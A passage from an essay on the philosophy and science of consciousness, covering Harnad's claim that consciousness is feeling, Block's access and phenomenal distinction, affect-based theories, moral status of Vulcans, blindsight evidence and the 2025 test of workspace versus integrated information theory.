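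In his latest work on language models, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2026) sets consciousness aside and asks what we are talking to when we use one. He argues that we are talking to "at least quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if we can make sense of its behaviour by treating it as having the belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that some philosophers offer this as a theory of real belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term. Harnad could accept the term and still hold that real beliefs are felt, because whether a system has a quasi-belief depends only on what it does.

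Chalmers also argues that the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not the abstract model or the computer it runs on. If he is right, and if language models ever feel, there might be a separate subject of experience for each conversation.

Harnad is much more certain. In June 2026, he told Claude that he was as confident that language models don't feel as he was that people and most animals do. He said this confidence came from empathy, not from an argument. As a boy, he kept his sweet wrappers and bus transfers in a drawer because he couldn't bear to treat them as rubbish. He got over this at 12 and became a vegetarian at 17, and he sees the change as his empathy becoming better calibrated, though still fallible.

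Earlier in the same post, Harnad had explained why chatbots easily take people in. Until chatbots, the only things humans had met that could talk were other humans, so they never developed any protection against cheats. Claude pointed out that Harnad's own empathy evolved under the same conditions, and might be just as unreliable when he sensed that a chatbot felt nothing. Harnad said he was tempted not to contest this, but replied that language models do cheat, because they have "crib notes" from countless people whose words were grounded. This is a good reason not to treat a chatbot's talk of feelings as evidence that it has any, but it doesn't justify being as sure that chatbots feel nothing as that other people feel.

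## Whether consciousness and feeling are the same thing

Chalmers usually asks whether a machine is conscious, and Harnad asks whether it feels. Harnad considers these the same question, because he thinks a conscious state is simply a felt state. He would like other authors to write "feeling" instead of "consciousness", "experience" or "awareness".

Harnad calls the other terms "weasel words" because each can refer to either doing or feeling. A burn is an experience that hurts, but engineers also say that a machine learns from experience when data change what it does. Perceiving a red mug can mean that the mug looks red to someone, or only that a device has detected the colour. In the discussion of *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining*, he went through his critics' sentences and asked whether each such word meant the felt or the unfelt kind. The test is useful because a theory of unfelt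 awareness can easily be mistaken for a theory of felt awareness.

### Two senses of "feeling"

"Feeling" also has more than one meaning. Narrowly, it covers emotions, moods and bodily sensations, such as fear, gloom and an itch. Harnad uses the word more broadly, for any state that it feels like something to be in, including seeing a mug and adding up a bill. In this sense, the claim that consciousness is feeling is close to a definition. It is a bolder claim if "feeling" has the narrow meaning, because it then implies that a creature without emotions, moods or bodily sensations could not be conscious, even if it seemed to see and think clearly.

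Galen Strawson pointed out in the 2011 discussion that people can accept Harnad's claim that all experience is feeling for reasons Harnad would reject. Some take "feeling" to mean sensory feeling, including moods, and may accept the claim only because they believe all experience is sensory. Strawson also prefers to keep "feeling" for the senses and moods, but he thinks understanding a sentence is a non-sensory experience. He therefore rejects Harnad's wording but accepts what Harnad means. The two agreed that they differed only over terms.

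Anil Seth was more worried about the word "feeling", which he called dangerous because it "reinforces a false distinction between cognition and affect", or between thought and emotion. Harnad answered that English speakers use "feel" mostly for emotion and touch, while the French "je sens" refers to emotion and smell. But it also feels like something to see, believe and understand, so his usage covers both thought and emotion. Harnad therefore does not make the false distinction himself, but his readers still might, and some objections to his claim do seem to come from people who hear "feeling" in the narrow sense.

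Harnad still uses the word "feeling." In *The Senses of Sentience* (2025), a conversation with ChatGPT, he objects to Nagel's question "What is it like to be a bat?" because we could ask it about a baseball bat too. He argues that if we ask what it *feels* like instead, the answer is "something" for the animal and "nothing" for the baseball bat. Nagel had largely answered this objection already by asking what it is like for the organism itself.

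### Access and experience

Harnad claimed that a state is conscious if and only if it is felt. He considered this claim substantive, though he admitted that "feelings are felt" is a tautology. He challenged anyone who disagreed to produce a conscious state that it does not feel like anything to be in, or a feeling that the conscious person does not feel. But nobody could find such a counterexample if "feeling" means any experience and "consciousness" also means experience.

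Ned Block drew a distinction that might supply such cases. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) called consciousness a "mongrel concept" and separated phenomenal consciousness, which is experience, from access consciousness. He thought he could not define phenomenal consciousness without circularity, so he gave examples, which included thoughts as well as pains. A state is access-conscious, roughly, if its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block did not require speech, because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

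Block's main example of access without experience is an imaginary patient with blindsight. Real people with blindsight can guess what is in front of them only when someone asks them to choose between a few options, but this patient learns to prompt himself. The knowledge that there is an X in front of him pops into his thoughts, as the solution to a problem might, and he can reason about it and act on it. He still says he does not see the X. Block would call the patient's visual information access-conscious but not phenomenally conscious, although the thought it leads to is both.

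Block's example of experience without access is more ordinary. You are deep in conversation when, at noon, you realize that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. Block thinks you were experiencing the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon.

Harnad called Block's distinction between access and phenomenal consciousness incoherent. He said that access without feeling "is precisely what toasters have", so it is not a kind of consciousness. The example is unfair to Block, whose definition of access consciousness requires reasoning and rational control of action. But Harnad could make the same point with a robot that passed T3, which might meet Block's definition without feeling anything.

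After that correction, Harnad and Block have little left to disagree about. Block defines access by what a state does in a system and denies that anyone can define experience that way, which is very nearly Harnad's division between doing and feeling. Block also had a similar motive, since he thought theorists were noticing an obvious function of access and crediting it to experience.

In *Availability*, Chalmers (1997) called the distinction between access and experience very useful and clearly conceptual, since we can imagine either without the other. He keeps both concepts, calling access "awareness" and experience "consciousness". Harnad prefers not to give the functions any name that suggests feeling. Harnad's policy makes confusion less likely, but "awareness" is no longer ambiguous in Chalmers's papers once Chalmers has defined it.

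The drill is a harder case for Harnad than the imaginary patient. He says that we know what we feel because we feel it, but if you were hearing the drill before noon, you were feeling something without realizing it. He could accept this and say that feeling does not require attention, or he could say that you felt nothing until noon, when your brain, which had been detecting the noise all along, gave you the impression that you had been hearing it. He could keep his claim with either answer, and you could not tell from what you remember at noon which one is right.

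### Rosenthal's unconscious qualities

Rosenthal thinks that a quality such as red can occur without anyone being aware of it. He calls the thought that makes the quality conscious a higher-order thought. This thought is usually unconscious itself, and becomes conscious only if the person has a further thought about it, as people do when they deliberately examine their own minds.

Rosenthal and Harnad agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Rosenthal accepted that unconscious perception is mere detecting, and that conscious perception is "*conscious* detecting, i.e., feeling". They disagree about whether the same type of state can occur both with and without feeling. Rosenthal thought it could, and complained that Harnad denied this without argument. Harnad answered that the two cannot be the very same state, because only one is felt.

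That answer overlooks the possibility that one type of visual state is felt on some occasions and not on others, just as the same kettle can be hot in the morning and cold in the afternoon. But even if Rosenthal is right about this, he has not found a counterexample to Harnad's claim, because he does not say that anyone feels the unconscious red.

Harnad compared building on higher-order awareness before explaining awareness itself to deriving results from Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved it. The comparison assumes that a thought about one's own state must be felt to make the state felt, which Rosenthal denies. Rosenthal then needs to explain why adding an unfelt thought to an unfelt state should produce a feeling. In the exchange with Harnad, he said only that a conscious state is one that we are aware of being in.

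### Wondering about Thursday's rain

Judith Economos offered her own experience as evidence that some conscious states are unfelt, calling it "testimony" rather than philosophy. She told Harnad that when she idly wonders whether it will rain next Thursday, it does not feel like anything, and it does not feel different from wondering about next Wednesday. She said she knows that she wondered, and about which day, but she does not know this through any feeling.

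Harnad granted that nobody else can judge what goes on in her mind. But he thought her authority came from being the one who feels it, and he asked how she could be an eyewitness if she testified that she had seen nothing. He also could not see how she told the two thoughts apart if they felt the same.

The point about telling thoughts apart fits badly with Harnad's insistence elsewhere that telling things apart is a kind of doing, which brains and machines can manage without feeling. Economos might know which day she had in mind because her brain keeps the two thoughts separate and makes the right one available when she speaks. Harnad would answer that a machine could have this kind of knowledge, and that this knowledge leaves out whatever makes her conscious of the thought. Economos agrees that something sets her apart from a computer or a zombie. She says it is knowing what she is thinking,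 and she considers it important not to confuse this with feeling.

Part of their disagreement is therefore about words. Economos admitted that "aware" and "conscious" were no better than "feeling". She compared people in this debate to occupants of closed rooms who each look at objects that have never had a common name and try to find out whether the others have similar ones. If she takes "feeling" in the narrow sense, she is saying only that idle wondering involves no sensation or emotion, which Harnad need not deny. Her remark about Wednesday is harder to explain as a difference in wording, because it suggests that two conscious thoughts about different things can be exactly alike as experiences.

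Philosophers discuss such cases as part of the debate over cognitive phenomenology, which is about whether thinking has an experiential character of its own, apart from the images, inner speech and emotions that often come with it. Strawson argues that it does. In a 1994 book he imagined Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listening to the news in French. The same sounds reach both men, but Jacques has a different experience because he understands what he hears. Strawson told Harnad that the richness of thought is perhaps most obvious to someone who lies awake in the dark, thinking of one thing after another.

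The philosopher Jesse Prinz, who holds that all consciousness is perceptual, argues that thinking has no such character of its own. He would say that understanding French changes other parts of Jacques's experience. Jacques hears separate words where Jack hears a stream of sound, he may picture what the newsreader describes, and the news may alarm him. On this view, wondering about Thursday is a different experience from wondering about Wednesday only if it comes with different words, pictures or emotions. We cannot use the example of Jack and Jacques to decide between Strawson and Prinz, because nobody can remove all these accompaniments and check whether any experience of understanding remains.

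Harnad's claim that consciousness is feeling requires only that every conscious thought feels like something, whatever the reason. Economos would refute him only if she had been conscious of a thought without experiencing it at all. She may have been, but she would probably have given the same report if a faint inner "Thursday" had gone through her mind and she had not counted it as a feeling.

Harnad compared their argument to a dispute among early twentieth-century psychologists. Researchers at Würzburg in Germany gave people small tasks, such as judging which of two weights was heavier, and asked them to describe what went through their minds. People often said the answer had come without any image or sensation that could account for it. Edward Titchener's trained observers at Cornell University reported faint images and muscular sensations, and Titchener thought the Würzburg observers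 had overlooked theirs. Nobody could settle the matter objectively, and Harnad thinks this is partly why psychologists gave up introspection for behaviourism.

The Würzburg psychologists, however, were closer to Strawson than to Economos. They described imageless thoughts as conscious states that were neither images nor sensations, rather than concluding that people do not experience them. Harnad would have called those states felt.

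### Theories that start from emotion

Some neuroscientists have defended views much closer to the narrow claim. They think consciousness began with affect (emotions, moods and other pleasant or unpleasant feelings) and still depends on it.

Jaak Panksepp studied emotion by electrically stimulating deep regions of animals' brains. Depending on the region, the animals showed signs of rage, fear or eager searching, and they worked to turn some kinds of stimulation on and other kinds off. Panksepp concluded that these ancient regions produce raw feelings in all mammals, and that such feelings were the earliest form of consciousness. Working to stop the stimulation is still doing, so the experiments are evidence of feeling only if we are willing to infer feeling from behaviour, as we do with each other.

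Antonio Damasio argues that the brain constantly tracks the state of the body, and that consciousness is built on feelings such as hunger, pain and well-being, which reflect how well the body is regulating itself. In 2001 Harnad remarked in passing that "Damasio's Error" was to "conflate the emotion with the motion". But Damasio does separate the two, using "emotion" for bodily changes that other people can observe and "feeling" for the experience of those changes. Harnad could still ask why tracking the body should feel like anything.

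Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist, applies this approach to the hard problem. He thinks philosophers made the problem look harder by focusing on vision. The brain can process visual information without any experience, so an explanation of visual processing leaves experience out. But nobody can have a pain or hunger they don't feel, so Solms expects that explaining what such feelings do will also explain why we feel them. He argues that they arise in the upper brainstem. Small injuries there can put a person in a coma, and children born with almost no cortex can still be awake, laugh and cry.

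Harnad agrees that an unfelt feeling makes no sense, but he says the same about unfelt seeing, and calls unconscious vision "detecting" instead. We could make the same distinction for hunger. A mechanism might register that the body needs food and make an animal eat without the animal feeling anything. The only reason we would not call this hunger is that we keep that word for the felt state. Solms still has to explain why the mechanism in our own brains is felt.

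The evidence from the brainstem is also limited. The children probably do feel, but they cannot say so, and others have to judge from their behaviour. The injuries show that people need a working brainstem to be conscious of anything. People also need a working heart to be conscious, but consciousness is not the same thing as a heartbeat. Similarly, consciousness could depend on affect in every animal without being the same thing as affect.

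### Vulcans

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers separates consciousness from affect by imagining creatures he calls philosophical Vulcans. They consciously see, hear, think and act, but they have no emotions, unlike the Vulcans in *Star Trek*, who have learned to control theirs. They never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or distress, but they can still have goals, such as advancing science, because they judge those goals to be important.

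Chalmers knows of no human being like this, but some people partly fit the description. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, does not feel physical pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness, though she has plenty of positive feelings. People with anhedonia, which is associated with major depression, may feel little or no pleasure.

If Vulcans are possible, consciousness does not require affect. Some philosophers might object that every experience is at least slightly pleasant or unpleasant. Chalmers replies that many everyday perceptions and thoughts seem neutral, and that standard scientific models of affect include a neutral point between positive and negative. This is a good reason to think particular experiences can be neutral. It is a weaker reason to think a creature could be conscious with no capacity for affect, because a neutral mood may still be a mood, just as water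 at zero degrees still has a temperature. Solms could add that a human whose affective systems stopped working would fall into a coma. That might make human Vulcans impossible, but a creature with a different kind of brain might stay conscious without such systems.

Vulcans do not completely refute the narrow claim, because they could have bodily sensations that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, such as the warmth of a cup. Chalmers's pure thinkers are a stricter test. They have rich conscious thoughts about mathematics or philosophy but no senses, emotions or motivation to act. Whether they are possible depends partly on whether there is cognitive phenomenology, an experience of thinking itself. Prinz's view implies that a thinker without any images, words or sensations would have no experience left, while Strawson's allows that the experience of thinking might remain.

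In ordinary English, we might say a Vulcan has no feelings, but by Harnad's definition it would feel something whenever it looked at a mug or thought about physics.

### Who counts as sentient

"Sentience" has the same problem. In 2025 Harnad wrote that "sentience", unlike "consciousness", is not a weasel word, because it means the capacity to feel anything. But Chalmers found that some writers use it to mean consciousness in general, some to mean only pleasant or unpleasant experience, and some to mean any ability to sense and respond to things, conscious or not. Richard Ryder, the animal rights activist who introduced the word "sentientism", used two of these senses in one passage. He wrote that he could equally have called his view "consciousism" if the word were not so horrible, and then described pain and pleasure as "the two great poles of consciousness".

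Many philosophers think sentience determines moral status. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, not just for its effects on others. Jeremy Bentham asked of animals, "Can they suffer?", and Peter Singer wrote that nothing can have interests unless it can suffer or enjoy things. By that standard, a Vulcan would have no moral status, however rich its conscious life.

Chalmers thinks it is almost obviously false that only beings with pleasures and pains matter morally. He says it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan, a conscious being without pleasure or pain, to save an hour's drive. He also considers people whose pleasures and pains are very faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it would be odd if losing the last trace of feeling made them stop mattering. If they matter much less, then so do real people with a narrow emotional range, which Chalmers also finds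 monstrous. A follower of Bentham might reply that people with faint feelings still have something at stake in what happens to them, while a Vulcan does not.

Smithies argues for a view of this kind in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*. He agrees with Chalmers that only conscious beings have moral status, but he thinks any reason to deny moral status to zombies must also apply to Vulcans. One of his examples is a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. We could not make its life better or worse, so Smithies concludes that it has no moral status even though it is conscious.

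Chalmers is unsure about the blob and somewhat inclined to give it partial moral status. He is more confident about creatures that consciously think or act, and he tentatively suggests that conscious thought is what gives a being full moral status. Smithies doubts that a creature without affect has any good reason to act. He borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who has a brute urge to turn on radios but no wish to hear anything. Chalmers answers that Vulcans are different because they pursue science for a reason, namely that they think it is important. He adds that neuroscientists distinguish the brain systems for wanting from those for liking, and think either can work without the other.

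This research makes it plausible that a Vulcan could have goals, but it does not show that anything can be good or bad for the Vulcan. A zombie might have the same goals in a functional sense, and Chalmers leans towards the view that zombies have no moral status. He therefore has to explain why consciousness makes goals matter even to a being that feels no pleasure at success or disappointment at failure. He offers the explanation, which he calls speculative, that things are genuinely meaningful only to a conscious being.

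Harnad's definition makes both the Vulcan and the blob sentient, but it does not settle how we should treat them. He wrote in 2011 that if a robot feels, protecting it from hurt is as important as protecting any other feeling creature. This gives clear guidance about a robot that can suffer, but much less about a Vulcan, which feels in Harnad's sense and cannot be hurt in the usual sense.

The choice of definition probably makes little practical difference for animals. Chalmers thinks affect is among the oldest kinds of consciousness, so an insect that is conscious very likely feels pain. He expects the definition to matter more for AI systems, because engineers have standard ways to build in something like perception and thought, but not affect. Machines might therefore become conscious before they can enjoy or suffer anything. People who think that only affect matters could treat such machines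 as tools, and might even leave affect out on purpose to avoid doing harm. If Chalmers is right, treating conscious machines as tools could do enormous harm even if they lack affect.

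## What experiments on consciousness measure

No instrument measures consciousness directly, which makes it harder to settle whether an insect or an AI system is conscious. Researchers can record what people say, what they manage to do and what goes on in their brains, and Harnad counts all of this as doing. They can therefore learn about feeling from experiments only if some of what they record reliably indicates it.

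### Comparing seen and unseen

The usual way to look for consciousness in the brain is the contrastive method. An experimenter flashes the same picture many times, so faintly that a volunteer reports seeing it on only some of the trials. The experimenter then sorts the brain recordings by the volunteer's reports and looks for activity that occurs only when the volunteer reports seeing the picture. Since the picture never changes, it can't be the reason the brain activity differs.

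When people see a picture, they also make a decision about it, remember it and prepare to report it, so these processes change between trials along with experience. Ferrante and colleagues criticized the contrastive method for failing to separate consciousness from them. An experimenter looking for the neural correlate of experience might find the correlate of remembering instead.

The picture may also produce a stronger signal in the brain on trials when people report seeing it. Some researchers try to remove this difference by comparing only trials on which people identify the picture equally well. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, warns that this could remove what they want to study. It might be like asking whether height helps basketball players while comparing only players with equally long bones.

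Experimenters can test whether someone saw something by asking, or by making the person choose between answers, such as "horizontal" and "vertical", and checking whether the choices are better than chance. The two methods often give different results. Phillips, in *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, lists many conditions in which people choose well while reporting little or no awareness, and traces the pattern back to an experiment from 1885. Reports depend on what people are willing to call seeing. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* points out that machines can also choose well, so good choices do not prove that anyone experienced anything.

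Some researchers respond by studying something easier to define. *Deflating inflation* quotes a paper by Ko and Lau, who wrote that they were interested in conscious experience but found it "hard to define clearly", so they tried to explain patterns of behaviour that presumably reflect it. *Deflating inflation* objects that Ko and Lau gave no argument for treating this behaviour as a guide to experience.

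### Reports as evidence of belief

Dennett's heterophenomenology uses people's reports as data without assuming that they are true. Researchers record what a person says, along with blushes, hesitations, hormones and brain activity. They interpret the speech as expressing beliefs, describe how things seem to that person, and try to find out what caused the beliefs.

Dennett gave two reasons for this neutrality. First, people have some false beliefs about their own experience. Most think they see everything in front of them in fine detail, yet they are surprisingly bad at identifying a playing card held out to one side. Dennett wants to explain why they believe this without assuming that it is true. Second, people miss some of what goes on in their own minds. For example, a word's meaning can affect their answers even when they say they never saw the word.

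Harnad was happy for researchers to collect data this way, though he called it "lie-detector science". His complaint was that even if researchers could use the data to predict feeling perfectly, their predictions would not explain it.

Chalmers complained that no description of brain processes and behaviour fully expresses what an experience is like, and he thought that a science of consciousness must take these "first-person data" into account. Dennett replied that he had used the research Chalmers recommended, including work on blindsight, to illustrate heterophenomenology. Dennett is right about how scientists work in practice. The experiments described below all rely on reports, choices, other behaviour and brain recordings, whatever the experimenters believe about experience.

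Harnad was less clear about how far we should trust reports. He wrote that people can't be wrong about what their feelings feel like, but also that science could come to read his mind better than he can. He thought the issue had no bearing on the hard problem, but experimenters still have to decide what to believe when someone's report and performance disagree.

### Blindsight

GY, the most studied person with blindsight, lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain in a traffic accident when he was eight. He says he has lost all vision to his right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. Yet when experimenters show him something on that side and make him guess, he does far better than chance. In some tests he gets the direction of a moving object right almost every time.

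Most researchers conclude that GY can use visual information without being conscious of it. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), Phillips argues that GY's vision is conscious but faint and unusual, and that GY is very cautious about reporting it.

Phillips relies on signal detection theory, a standard model of how people decide whether something is there. Each time someone looks, the eyes and brain produce a signal that varies randomly in strength but is stronger on average when there is something to see. The person's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The person says "yes" only when the signal passes a threshold called the criterion. If the task is to say which of two time intervals contained a light, the person can pick the one with the stronger signal, so the criterion has almost no effect.

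A cautious person can therefore seem blind when asked whether a light appeared, yet do well when asked which interval it appeared in. Suppose d′ is 2 and the criterion is 2 standard deviations above the neutral point halfway between the two averages. The person will say "yes" to only about 16% of the lights but will pick the correct interval about 92% of the time. Phillips cites measurements by Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey, who found that GY's criterion was about 2 when he had to say yes or no, and about 0 when he had to pick an interval.

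Caution does not easily explain all their results. In theory, sensitivity in the two-interval task should be √2 times sensitivity in the yes-or-no task. GY's results fit this rule for moving objects, but for still ones he did better in the two-interval task than the rule predicts. Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested that his criterion for still objects shifts from trial to trial, which would make him look less sensitive in the yes-or-no task than he is. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept this possibility but ask why the criterion should shift only for still objects. They suggest that GY has trouble keeping his criterion steady for these objects because he isn't conscious of them.

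Michel and Lau put more weight on an experiment by Persaud and colleagues, who showed GY weaker images on his good side so that he could tell images apart equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and only 3% on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet on his answers on both sides, so he was not simply more timid about his blind side. But his bets distinguished right answers from wrong ones less reliably on that side.

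Phillips replies that equal scores do not show that things look equally clear. A colour-blind driver can use a traffic light's position to tell that it is red, as reliably as someone who sees the colour. GY might likewise get the right answer from an experience so unlike normal vision that he does not call it seeing. Michel and Lau find this ad hoc unless Phillips can say what else such an experience does.

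A further experiment shows how hard it is to test for consciousness without relying on reports. Persaud and Cowey asked GY to name the place where a striped patch had *not* appeared. In 62% of trials with high-contrast patches on his blind side, he wrongly named the place where the patch had appeared, almost as often as when they asked him to name that place (64%). They concluded that he was not conscious of the patch, because otherwise he would have used the information to avoid naming its location. But Phillips points out that GY may have followed the rule "answer as before unless I see it". If he was also reluctant to say that he saw anything, he would have made the same mistakes even while conscious of the patch.

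Other patients give some support to each side. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) report two experiments in which a patient, GR, showed the usual signs of blindsight, and a third suggesting that GR had severely degraded conscious vision. According to *The nature of blindsight*, some patients do better when asked whether they are "aware" of something than when asked whether they "see" it. However, Michel and Lau mention a patient who reported awareness on more than half the trials but performed at chance in four of five tasks. That patient may have known that something was there without experiencing the features needed to answer correctly.

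The performance-matching result seems hard to explain by caution alone. Michel and Lau need only show that blindsight patients are not conscious of the features they use to answer, not that they experience nothing at all. Still, the argument depends on which experiences we think go unreported, and nobody has found a way to check which ones do without relying on some other kind of behaviour.

GY has no unfelt feelings on either view. If Michel and Lau are right, he detects some things without feeling anything that represents them, which is the kind of process Harnad calls detecting. If Phillips is right, GY has the relevant feelings but does not report them as seeing. Michel and Lau's view supports Harnad's claim that discrimination can occur without feeling, but it doesn't show that unfelt vision can do everything felt vision does. GY's guesses did not keep him from walking into lamp-posts,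 and Michel and Lau know of no evidence that blindsight patients use their blind side in everyday life.

### Words and faces too brief to see

Experimenters can produce a similar pattern in people with healthy brains by flashing a word or picture for a few hundredths of a second and then covering it with another image, called a mask. In masked priming, they test whether the hidden item affects how people respond to something visible.

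Dennett used the processing of masked words as an example of a mental process that people know nothing about, though he noted that some researchers might think people are conscious of the word for an instant and immediately forget it. Harnad complained that we can't be sure whether people felt anything in this case. He would rather start with a pinch, because nobody doubts that it hurts. This makes sense if we want to know why anything feels like something. But researchers who want to know what feeling adds need cases in which the same information affects people both when they feel something and when they don't.

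Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham looked for such cases by varying the delay between a shape and its mask. People identified the shape equally well with delays of 33 and 104 milliseconds, but they reported seeing it less often at the shorter delay. This would be a mild form of blindsight in people with undamaged brains. Phillips cites a simpler explanation by Jannati and Di Lollo. They propose that at 33 milliseconds the shape and mask blend into one object, and people can infer the shape from it without feeling that they saw the shape itself, while at 104 milliseconds they see two separate objects.

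Masked faces can also affect what people like. In a 1993 experiment, Murphy and Zajonc showed people a happy or angry face and then asked them to judge an unfamiliar written character. The expression affected their judgment when the face appeared too briefly to see, but not when they could see it. This counts against the idea that the hidden faces worked because people saw them faintly, since we might expect a clearer view to have a stronger effect. But people who can see a face may realize that it has nothing to do with the character and ignore it.

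### An emotion nobody reports

Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, tested whether hidden faces could change what people do without changing how they say they feel. They asked 39 students how thirsty they were and then had them sort faces by sex. A hidden face appeared for 16 milliseconds just before each visible face, which had a neutral expression. After eight hidden faces that were all happy, all neutral or all angry, the students rated their mood and poured themselves as much of a lemon-lime drink as they wanted. Half the ratings came before the drink and half after.

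The hidden faces made a large difference to thirsty students. The figures are estimates for someone one standard deviation thirstier than average.

| Hidden faces | Poured | Drunk |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 37 ml | 12 ml |
| Neutral | 58 ml | 29 ml |
| Happy | 79 ml | 46 ml |

The faces had no significant effect on students who were not thirsty, or on anyone's mood ratings. Thirsty students rated their mood slightly lower after happy faces than after angry ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. When the experimenters later flashed the faces again and asked students to pick each one from a pair, they were right 51.6% of the time, about what they would get by guessing.

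In a second study, 29 students took a single sip. Thirsty students who rated the drink immediately would pay about 38 cents a can after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. Students' ratings of 20 mood words, such as "excited" and "irritable", again did not differ reliably.

Both groups were small, so the failure to find a change in mood does not show that there was none. In the first study, the faces had a significant effect on pouring and drinking only when Winkielman and colleagues took thirst into account, and the effect did not appear in a second round, when they reversed the expressions. In the second study, the faces no longer influenced the price students would pay if they completed the mood questionnaire first, so a brief feeling could have passed before they got through all 20 words. The first study is better evidence on this point, because participants answered only two quick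 questions about mood and arousal.

In *Unconscious emotion*, Winkielman and Berridge (2004) concluded that an emotion can be "genuinely unconscious". Harnad thinks unfelt feelings make no sense, but he could accept their result by calling the students' response a reaction rather than a feeling. Under Damasio's definitions, it would also be an emotion without a feeling.

The result matters more for Solms, who hopes to explain why we have feelings such as hunger by explaining what they do. If a positive or negative reaction that people don't feel can make them drink more, then part of what such feelings do can happen without the feelings. But the hidden faces affected only people who were already thirsty and presumably felt their thirst, so the experiment does not show that anyone would look for a drink without feeling anything.

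### A bet about the brain

Koch and Crick had spent years looking for the neural correlate of consciousness when Koch made a bet with Chalmers in June 1998. Koch bet a case of wine that researchers would find a "clear" neural pattern underlying consciousness within 25 years, Scientific American reported. According to The New York Times (2023), Koch and Chalmers were talking late at night in a bar in Bremen, where they were attending a conference.

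On 23 June 2023, at a conference in New York, Koch and Chalmers publicly agreed that nobody had found it yet. In WYSO's *A 25 year-old bet on human consciousness gets settled* (2023), Koch said he had conceded on stage and given Chalmers six bottles of fine wine. Upworthy's *A neuroscientist and philosopher's 1998 bet on consciousness* quotes him on why he made the bet: "When you're young, you've got to believe things will be simple."

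Chalmers told WYSO that his bet with Koch was about finding the neural correlate of consciousness. Some accounts make it sound more ambitious. *Chalmers/Koch bet regarding consciousness* (Leiter, 2023) quotes a news report that Koch had predicted the discovery of the mechanism by which neurons produce consciousness. On Chalmers's description, Koch could have won without anyone solving the hard problem, so Chalmers's victory is no evidence that the hard problem is insoluble. It shows that even the correlate was harder to find than Koch had expected.

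### Testing two theories together

The study that helped settle the bet compared global neuronal workspace theory with integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and what would count as failure, and neutral teams did the research. Ferrante and colleagues published the full results in *Nature* in 2025.

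| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity carry information about what someone sees? | The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, must carry it | The back of the cortex carries it best, and the prefrontal cortex adds nothing |
| What happens while the picture stays in view? | A burst of prefrontal activity when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back of the cortex for as long as it is in view |
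| Which areas work together? | Prefrontal areas briefly link up with areas specialized for faces or objects | Early and later visual areas stay linked throughout |

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to watch for particular targets, but the researchers were mostly interested in the other pictures. The researchers scanned 120 people with functional MRI, recorded magnetic signals from the brains of 102, and recorded from electrodes already inside the brains of 34 patients with epilepsy.

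Both theories passed part of the first test. Using the electrode recordings, a computer could distinguish faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy from activity at the back of the brain, and about 70% from prefrontal activity. But the prefrontal cortex carried little or no information about which way a face was turned, although people could plainly see it. In the magnetic recordings, the computer identified the direction correctly 35% of the time, when guessing would give 33%.

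The second test was worse for workspace theory. The theory predicted bursts of prefrontal activity both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the picture was in view, which was enough for integrated information theory to pass. But information there about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen.

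The planned version of the third test supported neither theory. A further analysis found brief links between prefrontal and visual areas, much as workspace theory predicts. The links at the back of the brain were also brief, although integrated information theory predicts lasting ones. The researchers had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, so they may have missed some activity there.

The study did not use the contrastive method, because everyone could see all the pictures clearly. This makes the failures hard to blame on weak signals. But the successes do not identify what makes activity conscious, since a camera's memory also carries information about faces. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that some might say they had tracked the processing of pictures rather than consciousness. They replied that they were trying to challenge two theories, not to find the neural correlate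 of consciousness.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the more important lesson of the study is about measurement. Another review, *Consciousness in the Brain* (2026), notes that the leading theories are meant to explain different things, some experience and others access or report. Phillips sees the same difficulty in the dispute over whether someone could have an experience without the prefrontal activity that makes information available for reasoning and report. Both sides can account for what people say and do. He doubts that better methods will settle the dispute, and thinks researchers need to look harder at the assumptions that connect behaviour with consciousness.

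Two plans published in 2026 extend these tests. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on monkeys and mice in which researchers will alter prefrontal activity. The experiments could show whether that activity affects perception, which recordings alone cannot establish. But the animals can't describe what they see, so the researchers will have to infer it from behaviour.

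*Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) compares integrated information theory with theories in which the brain constantly predicts what its senses will detect. Each eye has a blind spot with no light receptors. Integrated information theory predicts that differences in how neurons are connected will distort the space people experience there, even if the neurons are inactive. This is an unusually direct prediction about what an experience is like, but the researchers still have to test it through people's judgments.

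### What a perfect correlate would explain

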